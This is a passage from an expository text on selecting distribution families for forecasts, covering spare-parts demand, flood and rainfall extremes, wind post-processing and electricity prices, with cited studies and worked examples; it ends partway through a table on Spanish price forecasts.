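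Forecasters can also use fewer parameters by drawing on what they know about the problem. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, estimated the uncertainty of annual GDP forecasts made up to two years before the end of the target year. Their German data contain 1,307 forecast errors at 525 horizons, or about 2.5 per horizon. They required uncertainty to grow with the horizon and then level off, rather than estimating each horizon separately. Their simplest model is a normal distribution whose standard deviation follows a curve with three parameters. Both this model and one that assumed only symmetry performed well, with coverage close to nominal.

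The effective sample size is also smaller than 1,307, because the errors concern only about 32 years and errors for the same year are related. Putting $n = 1{,}307$ into the $k/(2n)$ rule would therefore greatly understate the penalty for extra parameters.

### Sharing shape across series

A forecaster with many short series can estimate a separate mean and standard deviation for each one but a single shape from all of them. With $m$ independent series of length $n$, estimating a shared parameter adds $1/(2nm)$ to the loss per forecast instead of $1/(2n)$. For a Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom, the simple rule then requires 561 observations in total, which a shop with 52 weeks of data per product would have with eleven products.

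Growth forecasters have pooled data across countries to obtain more observations of rare events. The United States has had only two banking crises since 1980, according to a classification that Plagborg-Møller and colleagues cite. In *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk*, Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated quantile regressions jointly for 11 advanced economies. In *Investigating Growth-at-Risk Using a Multicountry Nonparametric Quantile Factor Model*, Clark, Huber and colleagues also use a panel of countries and give the larger number of tail observations as an advantage.

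Pooling assumes that the series have something in common. Plagborg-Møller and colleagues estimated negative average skewness for five of their eleven countries and positive for the other six. If those signs are right, a common skewness parameter would be wrong for many of the countries, however precisely it was estimated. But some of the differences may be estimation error, which pooling would reduce. A hierarchical model is a compromise that gives each country its own shape but shrinks it towards the group's average, by an amount that depends partly on the data. Crises also hit many countries in the same quarter, so eleven countries provide far less than eleven times the information of one.

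Hydrologists have pooled data in this way for decades, because they often need to estimate the flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding each year and may have only 30 years of records. They usually fit a generalised extreme value distribution to the largest flow of each year. It has a location, a scale and a shape parameter $\xi$, and a larger $\xi$ means a heavier upper tail. If the true $\xi$ is zero, the standard error of its estimate from 30 years of data is about 0.13.

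For a river with a location of 100 cubic metres per second and a scale of 30, the 1% flood is 238 if $\xi = 0$, 205 if $\xi$ is one standard error lower and 287 if it is one standard error higher. With 30 years of data from each of 20 sites, the standard error of a shared $\xi$ falls to 0.03 and the range narrows to 229–247.

To pool the sites, hydrologists divide each site's annual maxima by a typical flood there, such as the mean or median, and treat the results as draws from one regional distribution. To estimate a quantile at one site, they multiply the regional quantile by that site's typical flood. The method assumes that the sites' flood distributions differ only in scale. An upstream lake or dam can make this false for one site, and the shared shape will then be wrong there even if more sites are added to the pool. One storm can also flood several rivers, so 600 station-years contain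 less information than 600 independent years. Even so, a precise regional estimate of $\xi$ should be more accurate than a site's own 30-year estimate if the site's true value is within about 0.13 of the regional estimate.

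## Choosing a family from thousands of data series

In their regional analysis, the hydrologists borrow a shape parameter from other sites but assume the family. A forecaster can also use a large collection of series to choose the family, by fitting several families to data from thousands of similar products or weather stations and finding which one usually fits best. The forecaster then uses that family for a new series that is too short to show which family fits it best.

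Customers might order a spare part about once every two months, three units at a time on average. A natural model for this demand is a *compound Poisson* distribution, in which orders arrive at random and each order has a random size. If $\lambda$ orders arrive per month on average and their sizes have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, monthly demand has mean $\lambda\mu$ and variance $\lambda(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. Demand follows the *stuttering Poisson* distribution if order sizes are geometric, meaning that the probability of one more unit is the same however many units the order already contains. It follows the negative binomial if order sizes have a logarithmic series distribution.

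For this part, the stuttering Poisson has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 7.5. The table compares it with a negative binomial that has the same mean and variance and a Poisson that has the same mean.

| Distribution | Months without demand | Stock for 95% | Stock for 99% | Stock for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 22% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Stuttering Poisson | 61% | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| Negative binomial | 55% | 7 | 13 | 22 |

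Five years of monthly data can rule out the Poisson, but they hardly distinguish the stuttering Poisson from the negative binomial. If the data follow a stuttering Poisson, its expected log score is about 0.013 per month higher than that of the closest negative binomial. Over 60 months the difference adds up to 0.77, or odds of about 2 to 1, and the negative binomial would fit better by chance in roughly a quarter of such records. Across a hundred parts like this one, the expected difference would be 77, which is overwhelming evidence for the stuttering Poisson. The parts can have different parameters, but they must share a family for this argument to hold.

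### Fitting spare-parts demand

Most of the spare-parts studies use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test. It measures the largest gap between the fitted cumulative distribution $F$ and the share $F_n(x)$ of the $n$ observations that are at most $x$:

$$D = \max_x |F_n(x) - F(x)| .$$

The test rejects the family if $D$ exceeds a critical value, which is about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ at the usual 5% level. At this level, the test rejects a true distribution in 5% of samples.

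In *On the demand distributions of spare parts*, Syntetos, Babai and Altay (2012) applied the test to about 13,000 items from the British and American military and the European electronics industry. Among their candidate families, the stuttering Poisson fitted more often than the negative binomial. They also calculated the stock and service levels that each family would have produced, because a family that fits well does not necessarily lead to good stock decisions. However, in *Spare parts management*, Lengu, Syntetos and Babai (2014) report that the earlier study used critical values that were too low, so its test rejected families too often.

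Lengu and colleagues used 60 months of orders for 14,874 domestic appliance parts and 28 months of orders for 496 commercial aircraft parts. They fitted four compound Poisson families, which differ in the distribution of order sizes. They estimated the parameters in two ways, by matching the mean and variance of monthly demand and by matching the mean and the share of months without demand. The table gives the percentage of parts for which each family passed the K-S test.

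| Order sizes | Appliances, mean and variance | Appliances, mean and zeros | Aircraft, mean and variance | Aircraft, mean and zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (stuttering Poisson) | 93.9% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Logarithmic (negative binomial) | 92.9% | 93.8% | 82.7% | 81.1% |
| Poisson | 89.1% | 91.0% | 72.2% | 77.4% |
| Pascal | 93.4% | 87.1% | 85.1% | 68.8% |

The high pass rates mean that most appliance parts are compatible with several families. The aircraft parts failed the tests more often, even though their records were shorter. This may be because the most common order size was between two and ten units for 60% of them, and families in which single-unit orders are the most common would fit such parts badly.

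The Pascal version has three parameters, one more than the others, and contains them all as limiting cases, so with ideal estimates it could match any of them. But it had the lowest pass rates when Lengu and colleagues matched the mean and the zeros. Estimates for a part with few orders are poor and can even fall outside the permitted range. For example, all four families require a variance at least as large as the mean, so when the sample variance was no larger than the mean, the researchers raised it to 1.05 times the mean. They concluded that it may be worth giving up some flexibility for a family that is easier to estimate.

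They also tried to predict which family would suit which part. Their scheme sorts parts by the most common order size and by the squared coefficient of variation of order sizes (their variance divided by their squared mean). For 6,461 appliance parts, the most common order was a single unit and this ratio was at most 1. The scheme assigns these parts the stuttering Poisson, which had a smaller $D$ than the negative binomial for about 65% of them when the fits matched the mean and variance. For another 2,781 parts, the most common order was also a single unit, but the ratio was above 1. The scheme assigns these the negative binomial, which had the smaller $D$ for about 60%. Results were mixed for parts that customers usually ordered in larger lots.

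So a part's order sizes contain some information about the best family, but a forecaster who follows the scheme will still use the worse-fitting of these two families for more than a third of the parts in both groups. Some of these cases are due to chance and do no harm, but others may be parts that need a different family. The forecaster cannot tell the two apart from $D$ alone.

### Giving the right tail more weight

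The K-S test is not well suited to choosing stock levels, because it measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which usually lies near the centre. For the shop's heavy-tailed demand and its closest normal, the gap is largest at about 87 and 113 units, where it is 0.087. At 152 units, the true 99% stock level, the gap is only 0.006, although the normal's 99% stock level is five units too low.

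Turrini and Meissner (2019), in *Spare parts inventory management*, therefore added a slightly modified K-S test that gives more weight to differences in the right tail and less to those in the left. They applied both versions to weekly demand for more than 4,000 items in the German renewable energy industry (2011 to 2013) and monthly demand for 5,000 Royal Air Force items (1996 to 2002). They used the tests to find the best-fitting families, then compared each family's fit with its performance in stock control. This comparison matters because the weighted test is only a substitute for the cost of a wrong stock level. The weighting also cannot make up for the lack of observations in the tail, since a Royal Air Force item with 84 months of data has, on average, less than one month above its 99% quantile.

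Jiang and Chen (2018), in *Modeling spare part demand data using transmuted or exponentiated Poisson distribution*, used a similar idea to estimate parameters. Because most stock calculations need an upper percentile, such as 98%, as Turrini and Meissner had observed, they fitted distributions by least squares with more weight on high demand. In one example, demand for electrical transformers over an eight-month delivery time had a mean of 99 and a variance of 3,725. An ordinary Poisson fit put the 98% stock level at 120 units. Demand exceeded this in 17 of 65 periods, whereas it should exceed a correct 98% level in about one. Weighting the fit towards high demand raised the level only to 126. The best of their five families gave 173, which demand exceeded in seven periods.

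The negative binomial was not among the five. With the same mean and variance, it would put the 98% level at about 260 units, which demand exceeded in one of the 65 periods. This is weak evidence for the negative binomial, because the periods overlap and contain only nine separate eight-month stretches. But it illustrates how much the result of a comparison can depend on which families are included, and even the best of those may be poor.

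Stock control researchers have raised the same concern about choosing whole forecasting methods. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) compares 38 methods for intermittent demand and questions whether the most accurate one is the best choice. Its example is a spare-parts supplier that must completely fill at least 80% of customer orders for 80% of the equipment fleets it serves. A distribution's average fit can be a poor guide to a target like this. Similarly, Lengu and colleagues consider their scheme less useful when the target depends on a single percentile.

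### Why short records pass and long ones fail

Sparse demand makes it hard for any family to fail the test. Suppose an appliance part had demand in only ten of its 60 months. If the fitted distribution matches the share of months without demand, the fitted and observed cumulative distributions both equal 50/60 at zero and lie between 50/60 and 1 above it, so they can differ by at most 10/60, or 0.167. The critical value for 60 observations is 0.172, so the family passes even if its distribution of order sizes is wrong. In the data from Lengu and colleagues, about 60% of the appliance parts had at most one order every four months, so many of the passes provide little evidence of a good fit.

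The standard critical values also assume that the forecaster fixed the parameters in advance and that the outcome is continuous. Fitting the parameters to the same data brings the curve closer to the observations, so the test rejects too rarely with the standard values. For a normal distribution with estimated mean and variance, the correct critical value is about $0.89/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1.36/\sqrt{n}$. The standard values also make the test reject too rarely when the outcomes are counts.

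The shop has the same problem with ten weeks of sales. The standard test rejects a normal distribution only if $D$ exceeds 0.41, but the true gap for the shop's heavy-tailed demand is 0.087. Even with the corrected critical value, the shop would need about 100 weeks of sales for a roughly even chance of rejecting the normal.

With a very long record, the test rejects families that are good enough for the decision. Suppose demand follows a Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom. The largest gap from the closest normal is about 0.005, and the 99% stock level differs by one unit. With 30,000 observations, the corrected test would probably reject the normal, although the error hardly matters to the shop. A survey that mixes short and long series may therefore find that a family "fits" mainly on the short ones. Comparing the families' scores on the same series, or the stock levels they imply,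 is more informative than counting how often each one passes.

### The tails of daily rainfall

Rainfall records are much longer than sales records, and engineers need the far tail to design dams and drains. *How extreme is extreme?* (Papalexiou, Koutsoyiannis and Makropoulos, 2013) used 15,029 daily rainfall records from around the world, each covering 50 to 172 years. It compared only the upper part of each record with the tails of four families, the gamma, Weibull, lognormal and Pareto, so the many days of ordinary rain did not determine the result. The gamma, a traditional choice for daily rainfall, has a light tail, while the Pareto has a power-law tail. The heavier tails agreed better with the observed extremes.

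In a companion study, *Battle of extreme value distributions* (2013), Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis fitted the generalised extreme value distribution to the largest daily rainfall of each year in each of 15,137 records, which were 40 to 163 years long. If the shape parameter $\xi$ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit. If $\xi$ is zero, it is a Gumbel distribution, which has an exponential tail. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is a power law.

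The estimates of $\xi$ depended strongly on record length. Short records gave estimates that were lower on average and more scattered. One reason is that a short record often misses the extreme events that reveal a heavy tail, as with the Student's t. A 30-year record has only a 26% chance of containing a year with rainfall above the level exceeded once a century on average.

After correcting for record length, Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis estimated that $\xi$ varies between stations with a mean of about 0.114 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. Nearly all stations would then lie between 0 and 0.23, which favours the power-law tail. Uncorrected estimates from 30 years of data, with a standard error of 0.13, would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.045^2+0.13^2} = 0.138$, three times the true variation. About a fifth of stations would appear to have an upper limit on rainfall, even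 before allowing for the downward bias.

The difference is large enough to affect engineering decisions. For a station with a location of 60 mm and a scale of 20 mm, the level with a 1% chance of being exceeded each year is 181 mm if $\xi = 0.114$ and 152 mm if $\xi = 0$. If $\xi$ is 0.114, an engineer who assumed a Gumbel distribution ($\xi = 0$) would put the yearly chance of exceeding 181 mm at about 1 in 420 instead of 1 in 100.

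Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis also found that $\xi$ may depend on geographical location. If so, the worldwide average is too high for some regions and too low for others.

### Forecast errors across 13,000 series

A forecaster can also survey past forecast errors instead of the raw data. *Tales from tails* (Spiliotis, Nikolopoulos and Assimakopoulos, 2019) tested eleven forecasting methods on the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition and on 10,000 series drawn at random from ForeDeCk, a collection of more than 500,000 business and economic series. For each series, it computed the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome, then averages the results over the forecast horizon.

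They fitted normal, lognormal, exponential and gamma distributions to these values for one method, an automatically chosen exponential smoothing model. The lognormal had the smallest K-S distance in both collections, 0.035 for M3 and 0.026 for ForeDeCk. The gamma came second with 0.050 and 0.060, while the normal had much larger distances of 0.188 and 0.218. The lognormal also had the best AIC.

But the standard K-S test would reject the lognormal in both collections, because the critical values for samples this large are only 0.025 and 0.014. The more serious problem is in the tail. The table compares M3's observed percentiles with those implied by the fitted parameters that Spiliotis and colleagues report.

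| Percentile of sMAPE | Observed | Lognormal | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 13.1 |
| 90% | 31.9 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 |
| 95% | 41.4 | 50.4 | 39.2 | 37.3 |
| 99% | 64.6 | 113 | 60.3 | 47.3 |

The lognormal describes the median well but puts the 99th percentile at 113, when the observed value is 65. Even the normal is closer at that percentile, and the exponential is nearly right. The lognormal is also too high in the ForeDeCk data, where it gives 117 and the observed value is 79. Although it has the best overall fit, it is the worst of the three families in the table for measuring the risk of large errors, which is what Spiliotis and colleagues wanted to do.

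These distributions also cannot be used directly as forecasts for a single series. They describe how the average size of the errors varies from one series to another, and taking absolute values discards the direction of each error. If every series had normal errors but some were much harder to predict than others, the sMAPE values would still be strongly skewed. To choose a family for its own forecasts, the shop would need the signed errors of many products, each divided by a suitable measure of that product's spread.

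Signed errors need not be normal either. Spiliotis and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Barrow and Kourentzes that compared the errors of individual and combined forecasts. Combining forecasts brought the errors closer to normal and improved safety stock calculations, but both sets of errors were still far from normal. The best family for the same data can therefore change with the forecasting method.

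### Raw data and the distribution of the next outcome

The spare-parts tests compare a family with a product's whole history. They therefore test how well it fits the *marginal* distribution, which doesn't account for what the forecaster knows about a particular month. The forecaster needs the *conditional* distribution, given the season, the price, recent sales and any other predictors in the model, and this can belong to a different family.

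Suppose monthly demand for a heater part is Poisson, with a mean of 2 in the six warm months and 10 in the six cold ones. Over the whole year, demand is a mixture of the two, with a mean of 6 and a variance of $6 + 16 = 22$. An analyst who looked only at this marginal distribution would reject the Poisson and might choose a negative binomial with the same mean and variance. For a 95% target, the shop would then stock 15 units all year, which is right in the cold months, but 5 units are enough in the warm ones. The negative binomial describes the whole history reasonably well, but the correct forecast is a Poisson with a seasonal mean.

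Flexible families are sometimes still needed when a model includes predictors. In *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*, Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2012) used models whose parameters change over time to compare three families on monthly demand for 1,046 car parts: the Poisson, the negative binomial and a hurdle shifted Poisson, which models separately whether any demand occurs and how large it is. They evaluated the whole predictive distribution and concluded that stock planning needs both changing parameters and a family more flexible than the Poisson.

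For some decisions the marginal distribution is the right one. An engineer designing a drain to last for decades has no forecast of the storms it must handle, so the long-run distribution of annual maxima is a sensible predictive distribution, provided that the climate does not change much. A meteorologist forecasting tomorrow's rain knows today's weather, so the worldwide survey is much less informative about the errors that remain.

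### Using the results as a default or a prior

For a new spare part with little history, the surveys support starting from a compound Poisson family. The stuttering Poisson and the negative binomial are both reasonable defaults if customers usually order single units. In the example at the start of this section, choosing the wrong one of these two changes the 99% stock by one unit, while choosing the Poisson leaves it seven units short. The surveys are more reliable for excluding badly wrong families than for ranking the good ones.

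As a part's own record grows, the forecaster should rely more on it and less on the default. The survey can serve as a prior for this. To choose between families, the forecaster can start with prior odds based on similar parts and update them with the log scores on the new part. But the share of series on which each family scores best is a poor estimate of these odds. Even if every part in a survey followed the stuttering Poisson of the example, the negative binomial would score best on about a quarter of the 60-month records by chance. A hierarchical model avoids this problem by estimating the true mix of families or shapes together with the noise.

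Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis's results are easier to use because they describe the variation in a single shape parameter after removing most of the noise. A new station with 30 years of data might have an estimated $\xi$ of −0.05. With the worldwide mean and standard deviation as the prior, the same shrinkage formula as for skewness gives this local estimate a weight of $0.045^2/(0.045^2+0.13^2) = 0.11$, so the combined estimate is about 0.096.

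| Source of the estimate | $\xi$ | 1-in-100-year rainfall | 1-in-1,000-year rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local record only | −0.05 | 142 mm | 177 mm |
| Prior and local record | 0.096 | 176 mm | 256 mm |
| Worldwide mean only | 0.114 | 181 mm | 270 mm |

The figures again use a location of 60 mm and a scale of 20 mm. The prior raises the 1-in-1,000-year level by almost half, so the result depends heavily on whether the new station resembles those in the survey. A mountain valley with unusual storms may not resemble them, and 30 years of data are too few to tell. The 1-in-1,000-year level also cannot be checked against any single record, since the longest covers 172 years.

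If the shop takes its default family from aircraft or appliance parts, it faces the same question of whether those parts resemble its own products. It would do better to test the families on its own products, even if it has only a few hundred. It could fit the same forecasting model to each product with several families, forecast weeks left out of the fitting, and compare the total log scores and stock costs. This would test the conditional distributions the shop will use, and its current products are more likely than aircraft or appliance parts to resemble the next one it adds.

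## Forecast tests in weather and electricity prices

Meteorologists and electricity forecasters have run tests like the one suggested for the shop on tens of thousands of forecasts. They fit models with different distribution families but much the same predictors, then score the predictive distributions on days left out of the fitting. The predictors account for the season and the current state of the weather or the market, so these tests compare conditional distributions.

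### From an ensemble to a distribution

Weather centres forecast by simulating the atmosphere. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so a centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting points. The resulting set of forecasts is called an *ensemble*.

The spread of an ensemble gives some idea of the uncertainty, but it is usually too small. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir (2013), in *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting*, found that the central 80% intervals of a 50-member European ensemble contained only 26.6% of observed German wind speeds one day ahead. Meteorologists correct such errors by *post-processing* the ensemble with a regression fitted to recent forecasts and observations.

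For wind speed, the standard regression uses a normal distribution truncated at zero. Its two parameters depend on the ensemble's mean $\bar{x}$ and variance $S^2$:

$$\mu = a + b\,\bar{x}, \qquad \sigma^2 = c + d\,S^2 .$$

The density is that of a normal distribution above zero, divided by $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ so that the total probability is 1. Suppose the fitted coefficients are $a = 0.5$, $b = 1.1$, $c = 2$ and $d = 1.5$. If the ensemble has a mean of 6 metres per second and a variance of 0.5, $\mu$ is 7.1 and $\sigma$ is 1.66, so the 0.95 quantile is 9.8 metres per second. If the ensemble mean is 1 metre per second and the variance is the same, the untruncated normal gives negative wind speeds a probability of 17%, so truncation changes the forecast substantially.

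Lerch and Thorarinsdottir re-estimated the coefficients every day from the previous 30 days, pooling all 228 stations. This gave them up to 6,840 pairs of forecasts and observations for estimating a few coefficients. Nearby stations have related errors, so the effective number is smaller, but by the $k/(2n)$ rule an extra shape parameter still adds very little estimation error. The test therefore mostly measures the error from a wrong shape, and its conditions are much more favorable to flexible families than those of a shop with ten weeks of sales.

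### Wind speed in three regions

The truncated normal has a light right tail, so it often gives strong winds too little probability. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir tried the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution instead, because they were forecasting the highest wind speed of the day and the GEV is used to model maxima, such as yearly floods in hydrology. They also tried a switching model, which uses the truncated normal when the ensemble's median is below 7.5 metres per second and the GEV otherwise.

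A GEV forecast can give negative wind speeds a positive probability, though in the German data this probability exceeded 1% in only about one forecast in a thousand. *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2014) proposed the log-normal for this kind of regression, which meteorologists call ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). Like the GEV, the log-normal has a heavier right tail than the truncated normal, but it excludes negative values. The paper concluded that the log-normal performs at least as well as the GEV.

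Lerch (2016), in *Probabilistic forecasting and comparative model assessment, with focus on extreme events*, compared all these models on three data sets:

- daily maximum wind speed at the 228 German stations from May 2010 to April 2011, with 83,220 forecasts
- wind speed in ten Hungarian cities from May 2012 to March 2013, with 3,150 forecasts
- maximum wind speed in the Pacific Northwest of the United States in 2008, with 27,481 forecasts

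Lerch added a mixture of a truncated normal and a log-normal. To assess forecasts of high winds, Lerch used the threshold-weighted CRPS,

$$\int_{r}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx ,$$

which keeps only the part of the CRPS above a threshold $r$. The weight depends on $x$ and not on the wind that occurred, so the score remains proper. In the table, $r$ is close to the 90th percentile of observed wind speeds in each region, and the mixture is the version fitted by CRPS.

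| Forecast | CRPS, Germany | CRPS, Hungary | CRPS, US | High winds, Germany | High winds, Hungary | High winds, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.263 | 0.803 | 1.353 | 0.211 | 0.112 | 0.175 |
| Truncated normal | 1.045 | 0.738 | 1.114 | 0.200 | 0.102 | 0.150 |
| Log-normal | 1.037 | 0.741 | 1.114 | 0.198 | 0.102 | 0.149 |
| GEV | 1.034 | 0.737 | 1.100 | 0.195 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
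| Switching, truncated normal and GEV | 1.033 | 0.735 | 1.105 | 0.191 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| Mixture | 1.030 | 0.736 | 1.105 | 0.194 | 0.100 | 0.147 |

Post-processing with the truncated normal improved the CRPS of the raw ensemble by 8% in Hungary and by 17–18% in the other two regions. Replacing the truncated normal with the best alternative improved the CRPS by at most a further 1.4%. For high winds, the best alternative improved on the truncated normal by 3–5%. In Germany, the gains came mainly from stations with high average winds, and when the threshold was raised to 12 metres per second, the switching model was 6% better than the truncated normal.

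Some of the GEV's advantage may come from how its width is set and how it was fitted, rather than from its shape. Its scale depends on the ensemble's mean, so the forecast widens on windy days, whereas the width of the truncated normal depends on the ensemble's variance. Lerch also fitted the GEV by likelihood and the truncated normal by CRPS. The log-normal is a cleaner comparison because it was also fitted by CRPS and uses the ensemble's mean and variance in much the same way as the truncated normal. Its gain over the truncated normal was 1% or less for high winds.

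Families whose average CRPS differs by about 1% can differ greatly in calibration. Lerch repeatedly drew 1,000 PIT values from each data set and tested whether they were uniform. In the German data, the test rejected the truncated normal in almost every draw and the mixture in 28%, or 12% when Lerch fitted the mixture by likelihood. In the American data, it rejected the truncated normal in 97% of draws and the GEV in 10%.

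### Narrower temperature forecasts

Post-processing usually makes forecasts wider, and some researchers have tried to recover part of the lost sharpness. Baran and Mihalina (2026), in *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, trained neural networks to output the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for temperature. They trained on 2017 data and tested on 2018 data from 122 stations in five European countries, with forecasts up to five days ahead. They added a penalty to the usual CRPS, equal to 0.006 times the width of the central 96.2% interval.

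In five network designs, the penalty made these intervals 8–12% narrower. The average CRPS improved in every design, by at most 2.6%. But coverage, which was already too low in four of the five, fell by about two percentage points (from 94.4% to 92.2% in one design).

The penalty alone can explain most of the narrowing. If the true distribution is normal and the forecast mean is right, minimising the expected penalised score gives

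$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}} = 0.676,$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the true standard deviation. The solution is $\sigma = 0.917\,\sigma_0$, so the penalised score is not proper and a forecaster who knew the truth would do best to understate the uncertainty by 8%. Coverage would fall from 96.2% to 94.2%, while the ordinary CRPS would worsen by only 0.2%.

An unchanged CRPS is therefore weak evidence that the narrower intervals are harmless. Baran and Mihalina suggest that the penalty also improves the networks' predicted means, which could explain why the CRPS improved. The experiment illustrates how little a moderate error in width changes the CRPS, but it does not compare families, since every network used a normal distribution.

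### Rainfall: three families with nearly the same scores

Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting rare exceedance events*, found that it hardly mattered whether they used the log-normal, inverse Gaussian or Weibull family for the amount of rain. They forecast the probability that hourly rainfall would exceed various thresholds, one to six hours ahead, at 268 stations in south-eastern France, using data from 2016 to 2018. A neural network combined recent observations with the output of two weather models to estimate the probability of any rain and two parameters for the amount.

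Baggio and Muzy compared the families on two scores. The Brier skill score measures how much the forecast improves on always stating the long-run frequency of the event. The Peirce skill score is the share of events that the forecaster warned of minus the share of non-events that the forecaster also warned of. The three families were close on both scores at all thresholds, with the Weibull slightly worse. Baggio and Muzy cite their earlier work on wind speed, where the Weibull, the gamma and a distribution derived from turbulence theory also had comparable scores.

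Forecasting a full distribution made a much larger difference than the choice among the three families. Baggio and Muzy also trained a separate network for each threshold, using only whether rainfall had exceeded it. For events that occur in about 0.4% of hours, forecast six hours ahead, the full distribution had a better log score (−0.019) than the threshold network (−0.031). The threshold network has few exceedances to learn from, while the distribution network learns from every amount of rain. In a simplified normal model, Baggio and Muzy derived that the ratio of the distribution method's squared error to the threshold method's shrinks in proportion to $p\log(1/p)$ as the event's probability $p$ falls. All three families improved on the threshold networks.

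Their explanation is that most of the predictable change is in the bulk of the distribution. When a storm approaches, the whole distribution shifts towards heavier rain, and any reasonable family can represent that shift.

The weight of the tail matters less when the predictors explain more of the variance. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a predictable mean and an independent error, both normal, with a total variance of 1. The outcome exceeds 2.33 on one day in a hundred, and it averages 2.67 on those days. If the predictors explain 90% of the variance, the forecast mean on those days averages $0.9 \times 2.67 = 2.40$, which is above the 2.33 threshold, so a forecast from any symmetric family would typically give the event a probability of around one half or more. If the predictors explain only 10%, the forecast mean averages 0.27 and the threshold is 2.2 error standard deviations above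 it, far enough that the weight of the tail affects the forecast probability.

Wind forecasts are weak evidence against this reasoning. The ensemble is less informative three days ahead than one day ahead, so the family should matter more. In the tests by Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, the switching model's advantage over the truncated normal for winds above 12 metres per second instead shrank from 7% to 4%. The evidence is weak because the predictors hardly deteriorated, with the truncated normal's CRPS rising only from 1.05 to 1.10, still far below the 1.55 of a forecast based on recent observations alone.

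The rainfall result should apply to other problems with strong predictors, as long as all the candidate families are suitable. The three families tested here allow for dry hours, exclude negative rain and are skewed to the right. Baggio and Muzy warn that similar scores do not make families equivalent, and that an unsuitable one could lose the advantage over the yes-or-no network.

Baggio and Muzy's test also does not reach the far tail. Rainfall exceeds their highest threshold in about 0.2% of hours, or roughly 18 hours a year, but an engineer designing a drain needs to know about much rarer events. Errors in such small probabilities hardly change the Brier score or the CRPS. Baggio and Muzy also split the dates at random instead of testing on a later period, and their scores include the data they had used to decide when to stop training. Both choices probably favoured all three families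 about equally, so they are unlikely to explain the near tie.

### Why electricity prices spike and go negative

Electricity is hard to store on a large scale, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. In European day-ahead markets, an auction sets a price for each hour of the next day. When supply is tight, expensive power plants set the price, and it can rise several-fold within hours. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (Uniejewski, 2024) attributes most spikes to unpredictable weather, power outages and transmission failures. When wind and sunshine are plentiful and demand is low, the price can fall below zero. This happens because some operators would rather pay to keep their plants running than shut down and restart them, and some receive a subsidy for every unit they produce.

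Market rules also affect the distribution. Spanish prices had to lie between 0 and about 180 euros per megawatt-hour until July 2021, when the limits changed to −500 and 3,000. Gamma and log-normal distributions cannot represent the negative prices that the new limits allowed. A normal distribution can, but it makes a spike and a fall of the same size equally likely. Johnson's SU, the transformed normal with four parameters, also allows negative prices and can have a longer tail on one side.

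### German prices: two outputs for a neural network

Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) compared the normal and Johnson's SU distributions as outputs of the same type of neural network in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*. Every day, they retrained the networks on the previous four years and forecast prices for all 24 hours of the next day. The inputs included recent prices, forecasts of demand and of wind and solar generation, and fuel prices. The data cover Germany from 2015 to 2020, and the test period is the last 554 days.

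They scored 99 quantiles with the *pinball loss*. For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ and an outcome $y$, the loss is

$$L_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & y < q.\end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the pinball loss is one tenth of the shop's cost from missed sales and unsold units. Its average over many quantiles is about half the CRPS. Marcjasz and colleagues obtained an average of 1.348 with the normal distribution and 1.299 with Johnson's SU, an improvement of 3.6%. Replacing a linear model with a neural network improved the same score by 11%, when quantile regression was used to turn both models' outputs into probabilistic forecasts.

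Results on other measures were mixed. The median of the Johnson's SU forecast had a lower mean absolute error (3.56 compared with 3.67), but its mean had a higher root mean squared error (6.17 compared with 5.96). The mean may have been worse because the networks maximised the likelihood, and a heavy-tailed likelihood can misplace the mean of skewed data.

The normal distribution did better on coverage at the 90% level. Its intervals passed a test of whether coverage was compatible with 90% for 20 of the 24 hours, compared with only 13 for Johnson's SU. However, a naive forecast that repeats an earlier day's price and adds past errors passed for 23 hours despite a pinball loss of 3.585, since wide intervals can have the right coverage and still be of little use.

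Marcjasz and colleagues searched for good network settings four times for each family, and the scores of individual networks differed by up to 10%, more than the gap between the families. The 3.6% gain appears after averaging the quantiles of four networks. Each family also had its own settings, so the networks differ in their inputs and sizes as well as their output distributions.

### Spanish prices and one absurd forecast

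Ciarreta and colleagues tested distributional regression on Spanish electricity prices from 2020 to 2024. They modelled each hour of the day separately and forecast one day ahead, which gave about 26,300 hourly forecasts for 2022 to 2024. They compared only the normal, Johnson's SU and sinh-arcsinh distributions. They had considered more families, but the fits for several, which they do not name, did not converge. The best performer is therefore the best of the families that could be fitted reliably, though a forecaster who needs a price distribution every day could not use a family that fails to converge.

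The table shows the mean absolute error and the pinball loss at four quantiles, all in euros per megawatt-hour. Lower values are better. In every model except the naive one, the location and scale depend on predictors.

| Model | Absolute error | 1% quantile | 5% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25.29 | 1.66 | 4.68 | 4.84 | 1.76 |
| Normal | 19.44 | 1.87 | 3.92 | 3.41 | 1.55 |
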